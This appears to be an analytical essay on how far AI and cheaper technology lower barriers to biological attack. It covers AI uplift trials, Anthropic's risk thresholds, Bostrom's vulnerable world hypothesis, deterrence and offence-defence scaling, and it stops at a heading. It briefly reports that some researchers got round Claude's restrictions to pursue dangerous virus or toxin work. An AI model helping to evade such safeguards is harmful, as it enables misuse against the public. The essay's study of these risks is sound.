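Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue against taking reassurance from this research. They write for SecureBio, an American non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, and have about sixty years of laboratory experience between them. They say people now use "tacit knowledge" to mean any know-how, from rare craft to what students learn in a practical course. They argue that the simplest form of misuse would need only foundational skills, so it is unwise to rely on attackers' inexperience.

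This reply correctly distinguishes beginners from graduates. If foundational skills are enough, the barrier keeps out most of the population but not the many people who have studied biology. Whether those skills are enough is disputed. Aum, which had graduates, is evidence that they are not, though only from the 1990s.

Companies now make DNA to order, contract laboratories carry out experiments for a fee, and machines do some work that once needed a practised hand. An attacker who can rent such services no longer has to pay the whole of F in the formula above. In *AI Makes Biological Weapons Easier to Develop*, the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (2026) reported the views of several Australian researchers. Brendan Walker-Munro said that having a method is different from being able to carry it out, and that the equipment and materials would still cost tens of thousands of dollars. That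 is far less than Aum spent, but it does not guarantee success. David Heslop and others expect automation to lower the practical barrier further.

Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new tools, including AI, require new expertise to deal with the problems they create, according to George Mason University (2024), where she teaches. That seems more persuasive for a new technique than for an established service, since customers pay a company for its staff's expertise. But a customer also gives up secrecy, because the company can check what is being ordered and by whom. In November 2026 the US government was imposing new rules on ordering synthetic DNA to deter bioterrorism, according to a report in *Science* listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Commercial services may well have made the work easier for a skilled person with a plausible reason to order, but they have probably done less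 for someone who cannot explain what the order is for.

### What AI did for beginners

A chatbot is a very cheap adviser, and a person needs no introduction to consult one. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much using an AI system improves a person's ability to complete a harmful task. The best evidence on beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026).

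The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone for four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials and without instructions. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could search the internet but not use AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology.

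The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Five of the 76 did so with the internet alone (6.6%), and four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%.

Those numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues therefore ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences between people. It suggests that AI makes someone about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial help, and the best guess is a modest help. People with AI also got further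 before they stopped, at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked.

The trial gives some support to both sides of the dispute about tacit knowledge. Only nine of 153 people finished the core tasks, although they were given a laboratory, all the materials and eight weeks of paid time. A real group would have had to obtain all of that itself and then combine the separate tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which would make sense if they needed to watch someone do the work. On the other hand, more than half of the internet group managed, unaided, a core task that people normally learn from a mentor and that the designers had expected to be hard.

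In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem in one of the core tasks, where people with AI asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. A beginner has no good way to tell that an answer is wrong. The reanalysis, by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, also reports that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

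This is the most important reason not to rely on the trial's result. Developers can correct wrong advice in the next model, and to some extent they have, but a new model doesn't make its users less clumsy. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so it isn't known how much the better advice helps a beginner in the laboratory.

The effect is much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across eight sets of such tasks, beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The gap between this result and the increase of perhaps 1.4 times in a laboratory is roughly what one would expect if AI supplies knowledge but not practice, but its size means little because the two studies used different tasks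 and measured different things.

### What AI does for experts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests each new model against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could stand in for the rare specialists whom even a well-funded team needs to develop a new weapon of this kind.

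In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said it was hard to be fully confident whether the model had reached CB-1, and that it would treat the model as having done so. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less obvious than with earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, by speeding up expert teams and improving their chances. In its September 2026 system card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached the same verdicts on CB-1 and CB-2, again with some uncertainty about CB-2.

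The first verdict looks inconsistent with the trial in Boston, where beginners gained little. But the verdict is partly a precaution, and it concerns models a year newer than those in the trial. It also rests on a different kind of evidence, mostly experts' assessments of plans and advice, with no laboratory work.

In one Anthropic exercise, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence for a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one, and Anthropic suggests that the AI model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The judges estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

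The exercise had only six teams. If all six had been equally good, two non-specialist teams would have taken the top two places by luck one time in five. No team worked without the model, so the estimate of time saved rests on the judges' opinion. The non-specialists were also microbiologists with doctorates, which makes them poor stand-ins for the undergraduates in Boston. The exercise is some evidence that AI helps good scientists work outside their own fields, but it is not evidence about anyone else.

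In a separate exercise on chemical weapons, Anthropic found that chemists with more expertise, and more skill at questioning the model, got more out of it. Others also benefited, compared with a small group who had only the internet. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological threats at King's College London, takes a similar view of the more immediate danger. *Artificial Intelligence Used in Experiments with Dangerous Viruses*, by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24 (2026), quotes her as saying that AI in that case amplifies existing expertise rather than removing the need for it.

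Anthropic is judging its own product, however. It has a commercial reason to find its models safe enough to sell, and perhaps also to make them sound formidable. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written outside the company, notes that the newest of the automated tests for CB-2 dated from May, before either of these models came out. Anthropic's handling of the June model does suggest that it took its own warning seriously. It released a public version called Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that at launch this version refused almost all questions about biology, which probably frustrated many paying customers who were biologists.

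The evidence so far suggests that AI has helped people who were already capable more than it has helped the weak, but this is less certain than it first appears because nobody has given both groups the same test. Beginners gained little from AI in a laboratory. Experts gained a lot on written tasks, but beginners also gain a lot on those. Experts' plans might run into problems in the laboratory too, although experts are much better able to notice a mistake before it matters.

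The known cases of misuse offer limited evidence for the same conclusion. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which people had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Digi24 notes that all five involved researchers. Some had found ways round the company's restrictions. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments, so some of these people may have meant no harm, and a company that monitors biology questions will naturally come across biologists. In 2025, police in India investigated a suspected plot to make a poison, in which a doctor and others had consulted chatbots. It is unclear whether the answers helped them.

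A capable actor in this sense doesn't have to be rich. A handful of trained biologists with a grievance and no budget would still be a weaker actor, but they would have the practical skill that the Boston beginners lacked, and AI could give them some of the specialist knowledge that a state would hire people for. The man the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters already had both the practical skill and the specialist knowledge.

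## How many people could attack, and what deters them

So far, few people have had both the ability and the desire to kill on an enormous scale. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that nearly everybody has the ability, because a nuclear bomb can be made from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard discovers the method in the 1930s, and the US government tries to suppress it by banning nuclear physics. Students barred from the subject speculate about the reason until some of them guess right. After the first cities are destroyed, the authorities start confiscating batteries and glass. Even Bostrom's optimistic version ends with abandoned cities, no electricity, and execution on the spot for possessing the materials.

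Bostrom thinks such a disaster would follow from the way the world is now organised, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The police cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns. Countries have no dependable way of solving global problems together. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. A Type-1 vulnerability exists if some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under these conditions, the apocalyptic residual would be extremely likely to devastate civilisation. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or something as bad, such as a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

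The easier an attack is, the less destructive it has to be to threaten civilisation. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb. If the same effort could produce a disease that killed billions after a single release, civilisation probably wouldn't last long. Hydrogen bombs that anyone could make would also threaten civilisation, even though each destroys only one city, because hundreds of people would probably each use one.

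His wider "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely, by this route or another, unless the world leaves the semi-anarchic condition. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

### Large numbers and small chances

Bostrom says the danger from easy nukes "almost follows from the law of large numbers". Suppose N people are capable of a successful attack, and each has the same small chance p of carrying one out in a given year. The chance that a particular person does not is 1 − p. If they all act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one successful attack is:

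1 − (1 − p)^N

If a million people (N) are able to attack and each has a one in ten million chance (p) of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 9.5%. With a hundred million people it is over 99.99%, and the expected number of attacks is ten a year. As long as p is small, only the product N × p matters, and there is an even chance of an attack within roughly 0.7 ÷ (N × p) years, which is about seven years in the first case and less than a month in the second. A tenfold error in p therefore matters as much as a tenfold error in N, and nobody has measured p.

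The formula assumes that the million people decide independently. Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers, but one man largely decided whether the sect attacked, so counting every follower separately would exaggerate the risk. Imitation would make the formula underestimate the risk of later attacks, though not of the first. Bostrom expects that after one such attack the idea would occur to people everywhere.

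The assumption that p is known and constant has a larger effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that p is one in a million and a 90% chance that it is practically zero. The average is still one in ten million. For a million people, the chance of an attack in one year is then about 6%, not very different from the 9.5% in the original calculation. Over a century, the original calculation gives more than 99.99%, but this one gives only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the risk was practically zero all along. A plausible average for p therefore doesn't show that disaster is inevitable.

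Multiplying the number of capable people (N) by an average person's chance of attacking (p) also assumes that skill and motive are unrelated, which may not be true. Someone with a scientific career has a lot to lose and has colleagues who might notice something wrong, though neither stopped the sender of the anthrax letters, if the FBI identified the right man. But people with the motive can seek the skill, as Aum did when it recruited science graduates. If an attack became easy enough, it might also come within reach of people too impatient or unstable to finish a degree, and then p would rise along with N.

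### Whether weak or powerful actors are the greater danger

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), John Sotos, a doctor in the California National Guard, used the same formula to estimate how long a technological civilisation is likely to last. He assumed that every attempt succeeds and that the first attack or accident ends civilisation. His p covers folly and incompetence as well as malice. To estimate N, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million authors' names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more papers.

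The first and third rows below use values from Sotos's examples. The other two combine his counts of authors with the chance of one in ten million.

| Capable people | Yearly chance for each | Years until the risk reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | About 700 |
| 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | About 39 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | About 700 |
| 1.56 million | 1 in 10 million | About 4.5 |

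Sotos uses the authors as a proxy for people who could exploit some future discovery, and accepts that far fewer were engineering organisms at the time. Others doubt that the pool is growing as fast as people say. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* lists among its "myths" the idea that amateur biologists working at home are a new resource for terrorists. No data support the values of p. Sotos adds that letting p vary around its average would make the outlook worse. That is true if some people are more dangerous than others, but false if, as in the example above, the uncertainty is about a single p that applies to everyone.

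Sotos builds on an earlier model by J. Cooper, in which ten billion people each have a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a disease that kills about half of humanity. Cooper found that extinction took 8,000 years on average, even though these figures imply about a thousand attacks in the first year. Presumably most of the 8,000 years pass after the population has become too small to produce many attackers.

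Even in Sotos's model, many people who are each unlikely to attack don't necessarily pose a greater total risk than a few powerful ones. He estimates that about two people can end civilisation today, the leaders of the United States and Russia. To be as dangerous as 180,000 biologists who each have a one in ten million chance of ending civilisation in a given year, each leader would need a yearly chance of about 0.9% of starting a war that ended it. Some Cold War historians would not find that figure absurd.

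*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives a much lower estimate, based on the record of past attacks. In that record, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as common. If that pattern held for attacks of any size and there were one attack a year, the yearly chance of an attack killing more than five billion people would be about one in 70,000. The paper calls this extrapolation naive, with good reason, since it applies a pattern found in far smaller attacks to one that would kill most of humanity. But unlike Sotos's p, the estimate starts from observed data.

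Neither estimate accounts for weak actors being more likely to fail. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model an attack as a chain of steps from intention to release, all of which must succeed. They assume that an actor's chance of passing each step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve, and that power is distributed very unequally, with many weak actors and a few strong ones. In this model, an attack would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

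An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose one strong actor has a 90% chance of passing each step, and a thousand weak actors each have a 30% chance. The strong actor is three times as likely to pass any one step, so over ten steps its advantage multiplies to about 59,000, which outweighs the weak actors' thousand to one advantage in numbers. Over three steps it multiplies to only 27, and the weak actors together can expect about 37 times as many successes as the strong one.

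This model concerns who is likely to be behind an attack. Powerful actors' attacks also seem likely to kill more people, so their share of the expected harm is probably even larger than their share of attacks. Under the model, AI advisers and companies that do laboratory work for hire would shift the danger towards weak actors if they removed whole steps or made the hardest one easier. Making an easy step easier would do little because, according to *Who Should We Fear More*, the hardest step is the main limit.

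Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, believes that one step is at least tens of thousands of times harder than those before it. He concludes that only well-resourced actors who set out to do harm could produce a new agent capable of global catastrophe. That factor is his judgement, and his argument does not settle whether weak actors could carry out smaller attacks. Nelson also seems to think weak actors get too much attention. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes her and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, complaining that AI companies focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and organised groups.

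Lone attackers could still become more dangerous. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that their yearly chance of causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gave them a certain amount of help. Those rates imply an average of about one such epidemic every 670 years without AI and one every century with it. Causing an epidemic is also much easier than ending civilisation.

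### Why most terrorists use guns and bombs

Terrorists seem mostly satisfied with ordinary weapons. Leopold-Cohen's *Is Bioterrorism Really on the Horizon?* cites figures from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. Over 90% of the incidents START analysed involved firearms, incendiary devices or bombs. Chemicals accounted for 2.7%, and more than half of those cases involved the drug fentanyl.

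Guns are reliable and can kill many people. In March 2024 four gunmen attacked a concert hall outside Moscow for about twenty minutes. According to the Russian figures in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Terrorists on the Rampage*, 143 people died, nearly seven times as many as Aum killed with nerve gas in all its attacks.

A group that wants recruits, publicity or political concessions has further reasons to avoid biological weapons. They work slowly, they might fail without anyone noticing, and a successful attack could disgust the people the group hopes to win over. These reasons matter much less to a group that wants to kill as many people as possible. Such groups exist, and Bostrom points out that both Aum and al-Qaeda tried to get biological and nuclear weapons.

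The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger from small groups is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 response to Bostrom, he says he has not seen a data series in which the harm done by individuals and small groups rises over time, whether through guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He quotes Sandberg, who had looked for such a trend and found no strong one. Sandberg had also compared weapons on a lethality index and found an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon about equally lethal per dollar. Hanson also worries that extreme cases are a bad basis for policy, partly because one can invent equally extreme scenarios in which a stronger government causes the disaster.

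Hanson also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. This is doubtful, but not wrong by much. In 2015 a pilot killed 149 other people by deliberately crashing a German airliner, though an arsonist in a crowded theatre might have killed as many in 1812.

Hanson's point about data is a good reply to the claim that small groups are already becoming steadily more destructive. It has less force against Bostrom's hypothesis, which is about a discovery that nobody has made yet and that might come without any trend leading up to it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, declared as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also answers the argument that any easy means of destruction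 would have turned up by accident long ago. He says that new weapons seldom come from accidents and usually come from people who understand something well enough to know where to look.

We can't tell from the record of terrorism whether biological attacks are rare because of weak motives or lack of skill, since either would produce the same record. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes their rarity mostly to technical limits and expects many people to have the motive if the means became widely available. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* expects such attacks to remain rare even after COVID-19 showed what a disease can do. McCann (2024), in *Outbreak*, says that only a few empirical studies of biological terrorism have been done. Aum is at least one clear case of a group that wanted to attack but was held back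 by technical failures.

Typical terrorists prefer guns, but the risk Bostrom describes comes from a few unusual ones. If 999 in every 1,000 terrorists would never use a weapon of mass destruction, their restraint would do much more to limit the damage from bombs that each destroy one city than from a disease that needs to be released only once.

### Retaliation, attribution and contagion

A threat of retaliation works if the attacker expects to lose more than he gains. Roughly, he holds back when

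q × L > B

where B is what he gains from the attack, L is what he would lose to retaliation, and q is the chance that his victim identifies him and strikes back. For a missile fired from a known country, q is close to one, provided the victim's own weapons survive. By the mid-1960s each superpower could be fairly sure of that, largely because of its submarines, and Bostrom notes that many strategists credit this with keeping the Cold War stable.

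The same threat may restrain a poor state, whose government has a capital, an army and usually a strong wish to stay in power. If it stood to lose a hundred times what it could gain, even a 1% chance of discovery and punishment would be enough to deter it. Attribution, the work of establishing who was responsible, can therefore be valuable without being perfect. A state that expects to be identified one time in ten has good reason for caution, as long as it also believes the victim would act on the evidence.

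The anthrax letters show how slow attribution can be. The FBI took more than eight years to close the case, and the man it blamed worked for the US Army. If a president had bombed a foreign country in the first weeks, that country would very probably have been innocent. This risk may make a government hesitate to retaliate, and an attacker may count on that. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, an article about a sect that gave hundreds of people in Oregon food poisoning, argues that states are more likely to use biological weapons in small, covert operations that they can plausibly deny. Its example is the Bulgarian government's poisoning of a dissident with ricin in 1978.

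Better attribution raises q, but it doesn't deter an attacker for whom L is zero, such as someone who intends to die in the attack. Deterrence may still work on the people around him. According to NSI (2024), an American consultancy, researchers have extended deterrence theory since the attacks of September 2001 from states to armed groups, the factions within them and their individual supporters. A financier or supplier may still have a family and money to lose. Deterring supporters helps against organisations but not against an attacker who needs no accomplices, and cheap, easy weapons reduce the need for accomplices.

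Contagious diseases make the most destructive biological weapons, but they put off most possible users because they may come back and kill the attacker's own people. This risk should restrain even an anonymous attacker who cares about a country, a religious community or a family, unless he believes he can protect them. It seems to have influenced states too. Montague notes that weapons programmes often chose agents that do not spread, such as anthrax, because they are easier to control. Members of the apocalyptic residual would feel no such restraint, and contagion would attract someone who wants everyone to die.

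States at least have governments that can be influenced. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) looks for ways to shape states' intentions so that they don't develop biological weapons. Those intentions could also worsen. *Biosafety and biosecurity challenges during the COVID-19 pandemic and beyond* describes a Washington think tank's scenario in which the damage done by COVID-19 leads many countries to make biological weapons a significant part of their deterrence. A poor state that did so would have to let its enemies know it had the weapon, and they would then know whom to punish if anyone used it.

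Anyone who uses threats to get something faces a similar difficulty. Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's computers and demand money, can stay anonymous because they collect payment in secret. But a movement that wants foreign troops withdrawn, or a province of its own, has to say who it is and what it wants, which exposes its members and territory to attack. The attackers who are hardest to deter are therefore badly placed to turn a cheap weapon into political power. They could do terrible harm to a strong state, and probably to poorer ones, without gaining influence over either.

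## Measuring whether cheapness helps attack or defence

A state that cannot deter an attacker has to stop the attack or live with the damage. The cheap-weapons argument assumes that stopping an attack costs more than launching it, or takes longer. Testing this assumption requires a way to compare the costs. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that "attack is easier than defence" could mean two things: money spent on attacking achieves more than the same money spent on defending, or striking first brings a large advantage. Most later scholars have compared spending and set first strikes aside.

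In 1995 Sean Lynn-Jones expressed the comparison as a ratio. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat a state that has spent $1 million on its defence, the balance is 3:1. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed nearly the same measure in 1998, dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Van Evera, in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), also suggests asking how likely an aggressor would be to conquer a state with comparable resources. He notes that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so by "offense dominant" he means only that attack is easier than usual. A new weapon can therefore move the balance towards attack and still leave defence cheaper.

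Lynn-Jones thinks many of the standard criticisms of this theory are unpersuasive, but he accepts that scholars still disagree about how to define and measure the balance between attack and defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe found one reason for the difficulty, which is that using a single ratio means assuming the ratio is the same at every level of spending, so if $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, then $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million.

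That is often false. A wall along half of a defender's border is nearly useless, because the attacker can go round the end, but if both sides double their budgets, the defender can finish the wall. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the Germans came through Belgium. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both France and Germany had had twice the resources.

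If a weapon and the means of stopping it both halve in price, each side can buy twice as much, as if its budget had doubled. We can therefore find out whether cheapness helps attack by asking what happens when both sides' forces grow by the same proportion.

### A formula for the outcome

Economists use a contest success function to relate what two rivals invest to how well one of them can expect to do. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's version, A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S is the attacker's success, which might be the area of land captured or the number of computers broken into. The expected value of S is then some function of the two investments:

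E[S] = F(A, D)

The function F differs for each kind of conflict. Once we know it, we can fix the ratio of D to A, let both grow, and see whether E[S] rises or falls. Or we can fix the level of success the attacker wants and work out how heavily the defender has to outspend the attacker. If growth in both investments helps the attacker at low levels and the defender at high levels, the conflict shows offensive-then-defensive scaling.

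In the paper's model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of N points along a front, and the defender doesn't know which. Only a limited number of troops can usefully fit at one point, and that limit is counted as one unit. To break through at a point, the attacker needs some multiple of the defender's troops there. A military rule of thumb puts the multiple at three, but one of the paper's examples uses two, with ten points. The defender spreads its army evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as it can to the limit.

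When each side has one unit, the attacker sends its whole force to one point, meets a tenth of a unit there, loses twice that amount, and gets 0.8 of a unit through. The attacker gets 1.2 units through when each side has two or three, 0.8 when each has four, and none when each has five. Only the size of the armies relative to the front changes between these cases.

The model leaves out nearly everything about real war, including reinforcements. But Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a model with several dozen parameters that also predicts that, as both sides' forces grow, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. They illustrate this with the Normandy landings. The Allies relied on deceiving the Germans about where they would land, so that German troops would be spread thin, and Sword Beach was already congested on the day. With much larger armies on both sides, the Germans could have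 guarded every plausible beach, while the Allies would have run out of room on theirs.

### Ten flaws in a program

The model of cyberattack bears more directly on cheap copies. A program contains N security flaws that nobody yet knows about. Attacker and defender both search for them, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it too. If each side finds flaws at random, the expected number of usable flaws is:

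E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

In words, this is the number of flaws the attacker finds, multiplied by the fraction the defender has missed.

In a program with ten flaws, suppose the defender outspends the attacker ten to one and finds one flaw (D = 1), while the attacker has roughly a one in ten chance of finding any (A = 0.1). The attacker can then expect 0.1 × 9 ÷ 10 = 0.09 usable flaws. If better tools make searching five times cheaper for both, A rises to 0.5, D rises to 5, and the attacker can expect 0.25 usable flaws, nearly three times as many. If searching instead becomes ten times cheaper, D reaches 10 and the defender finds all ten flaws, leaving none for the attacker to use.

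The outcome is very different when the attacker has the larger budget, such as a well-funded criminal group searching for vulnerabilities in software that a volunteer maintains. The last column below shows the results with the budgets reversed.

| Effort becomes cheaper by | Usable flaws if the defender outspends the attacker 10 to 1 | Usable flaws if the attacker outspends the defender 10 to 1 |
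|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 5 times | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| 10 times | 0 | 9 |
| 50 times | 0 | 5 |
| 100 times | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, falling costs help the attacker first and the defender later. The rich defender is safe after a tenfold fall, but the poor one is not safe until a hundredfold fall. Between those points, the poor defender is far worse off than if the tools had stayed expensive. So a change that eventually favours defence can first favour the strong over the weak for a long time.

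If the defender spends k times as much as the attacker, and k is at least one, the attacker does best when the defender has found exactly half of the N flaws. The attacker can then expect N/(4k) usable flaws. With ten flaws and k = 10, this maximum is 0.25, so the fivefold fall in cost happened to be the worst possible one for the defender. With equal budgets, the maximum is 2.5.

The same formula shows why no single spending ratio can describe the balance. Suppose the defender wants to hold the attacker to 0.09 usable flaws. If the defender spends 1 unit, it must outspend the attacker by 10 to 1. The required ratio rises to 28 to 1 at 5 units, falls back to 10 to 1 at 9 units, and is only 1.1 to 1 at 9.9 units.

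All this assumes that the tools become cheaper for both sides. If effort becomes ten times cheaper for the attacker alone, A rises to 1, D stays at 1, and the result rises from 0.09 to 0.9. An AI tool that finds flaws could have that effect if attackers started using it years before defenders did.

Garfinkel and Dafoe tested some of the other assumptions. If both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the formula predicts, and automated tools may well overlap more in what they find than human experts do. The model also leaves out new flaws, but programmers add them all the time, so a real defender has to find flaws faster than they appear. And it treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it, although somebody still has to write a repair and every user has to install it.

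The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that an attacker is unlikely to have found the same flaw as a defender, so defenders achieve little by searching for flaws. A 2017 RAND Corporation study supported him, though not conclusively. If he was right, defenders in 2019 had found only a small share of the flaws in software, which put software at the end of the curve where the next improvement in tools would help attackers.

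### Four conditions

Garfinkel and Dafoe then ask what an invasion and a search for flaws have in common. They treat any attack as a contest over a set of ways in, and show that four conditions together are enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling:

- **Local defence superiority:** where the defender covers one way in as fully as possible, an attack there achieves almost nothing.
- **Defensive saturation:** above some level of investment, the defender covers every way in as fully as possible.
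- **Gap exploitation:** at some lower level, the attacker is likely to cover at least one way in much better than the defender does, and so achieves something there.
- **Aggregative success:** the whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any point.

When investment is very low, neither side can do much. As it grows, the attacker finds gaps in the defence. Eventually the defender fills the last gap, and further attacking effort gains nothing.

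Saturation is the condition most likely to fail, because it requires a limited number of ways in and a defender with the resources to cover them all. Software has a limited number of flaws, and a military front has a limited length. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave some cases, including attacks with pathogens, to later work.

### Missiles against a ship

Missile defence probably fails the test. In a standard model, an attacker fires A missiles at a ship and the defender shares D interceptors equally among them. Each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its target, and each missile that survives has a chance Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is:

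E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose P is 0.5 and Q is 0.8. If ten missiles face twenty interceptors, each missile faces two and has a one in four chance of getting past both. Multiplying by Q gives two hits on average. A hundred missiles against two hundred interceptors give twenty hits. The share that gets through depends only on the ratio D/A, so when both sides grow by the same factor, the number of hits also grows by that factor and never falls.

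A defender can still keep the damage steady by adding interceptors faster than the attacker adds missiles, but this soon becomes expensive. To hold the average at two hits against twenty missiles, the ship needs sixty interceptors, three times as many as before. Against forty missiles it needs 160, eight times the original number for four times as many missiles.

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could fill the sky with so many interceptors that nothing got past, because the interceptors would start to get in each other's way and no ship could carry enough of them. They are less doubtful about defending drones, which can hover, coordinate closely, and take on several attackers in turn. A large enough swarm might therefore cover every approach to a target. They call this plausible but far from certain, and as of 2019 nobody had fought such a battle.

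### Cheap drones over Ukraine

Russia's war on Ukraine has since provided a messy test. The Geran-2, derived from the Iranian Shahed-136, is a propeller-driven drone that flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on its target. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania desarrolla interceptores de 20.000 euros para contrarrestar los drones a reacción* (2026) gives an estimated production cost of about $70,000.

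Military analysts compare such weapons by the cost-exchange ratio, which is the defender's cost to stop an attack divided by the attack's cost. A ratio above one means the defender spends more than the attacker. The table shows the price of a single shot from various weapons divided by the price of a Geran-2. The prices come from Libertad Digital and from Delo.ua's *Реактивные "Шахеды" изменяют цену защиты* (2026), a Ukrainian business site's analysis of interception costs since 2022.

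| Weapon | Approximate price | Price ÷ $70,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AIM-120 missile, fired by the NASAMS system Ukraine received in 2022 | $960,000 | 14 |
| AIM-9X missile | $500,000 | 7 |
| APKWS guided rocket | $35,000 | 0.5 |
| New small Ukrainian missile (price ceiling) | $20,000 | 0.3 |
| Griffen interceptor, for jet drones | Under $10,000 | Under 0.15 |
| Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 | 0.04 |

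In 2022 Ukraine might fire a million-dollar missile at a $70,000 drone. It then used machine guns and anti-aircraft cannon, and in 2025 it began buying small interceptor drones in bulk. By that December the defence ministry was receiving nearly 950 of them a day, Delo.ua reports. In February 2026 interceptor drones destroyed more than 70% of the Shahed-type drones shot down over Kyiv, according to Ukrainian military figures in Libertad Digital. *Ukrainian Sting interceptors destroyed more than 15,000 Russian drones in one year* (UA.News, 2026) reports that over 10,000 of these were attack drones, but its figures come from the manufacturer's press release, which is not independent evidence.

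The price of one shot understates the cost of a kill. Delo.ua's *Дешевый дрон не означает дешевое сбитие* gives a hypothetical case in which a unit uses 200 interceptors at $10,000 each to shoot down 100 jet drones, and spends another $400,000 on radar, crews and maintenance. Each kill then costs $24,000. If the unit uses the same number of $20,000 missiles instead, each kill costs $44,000. An expensive missile that hits on the first try can also cost less than three cheap drones. With two Sting interceptors per kill and the same overheads, shooting down an ordinary Shahed would cost about $9,000, which is still only an eighth of the Shahed's price.

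For this weapon, the cost-exchange ratio fell from well above one to well below it in about three years. It fell because defenders found a way to use the same motors, cameras and radio links that had made small drones cheap, not because attack became more expensive, and the poorer of the two countries benefited.

### Jet engines and the next round

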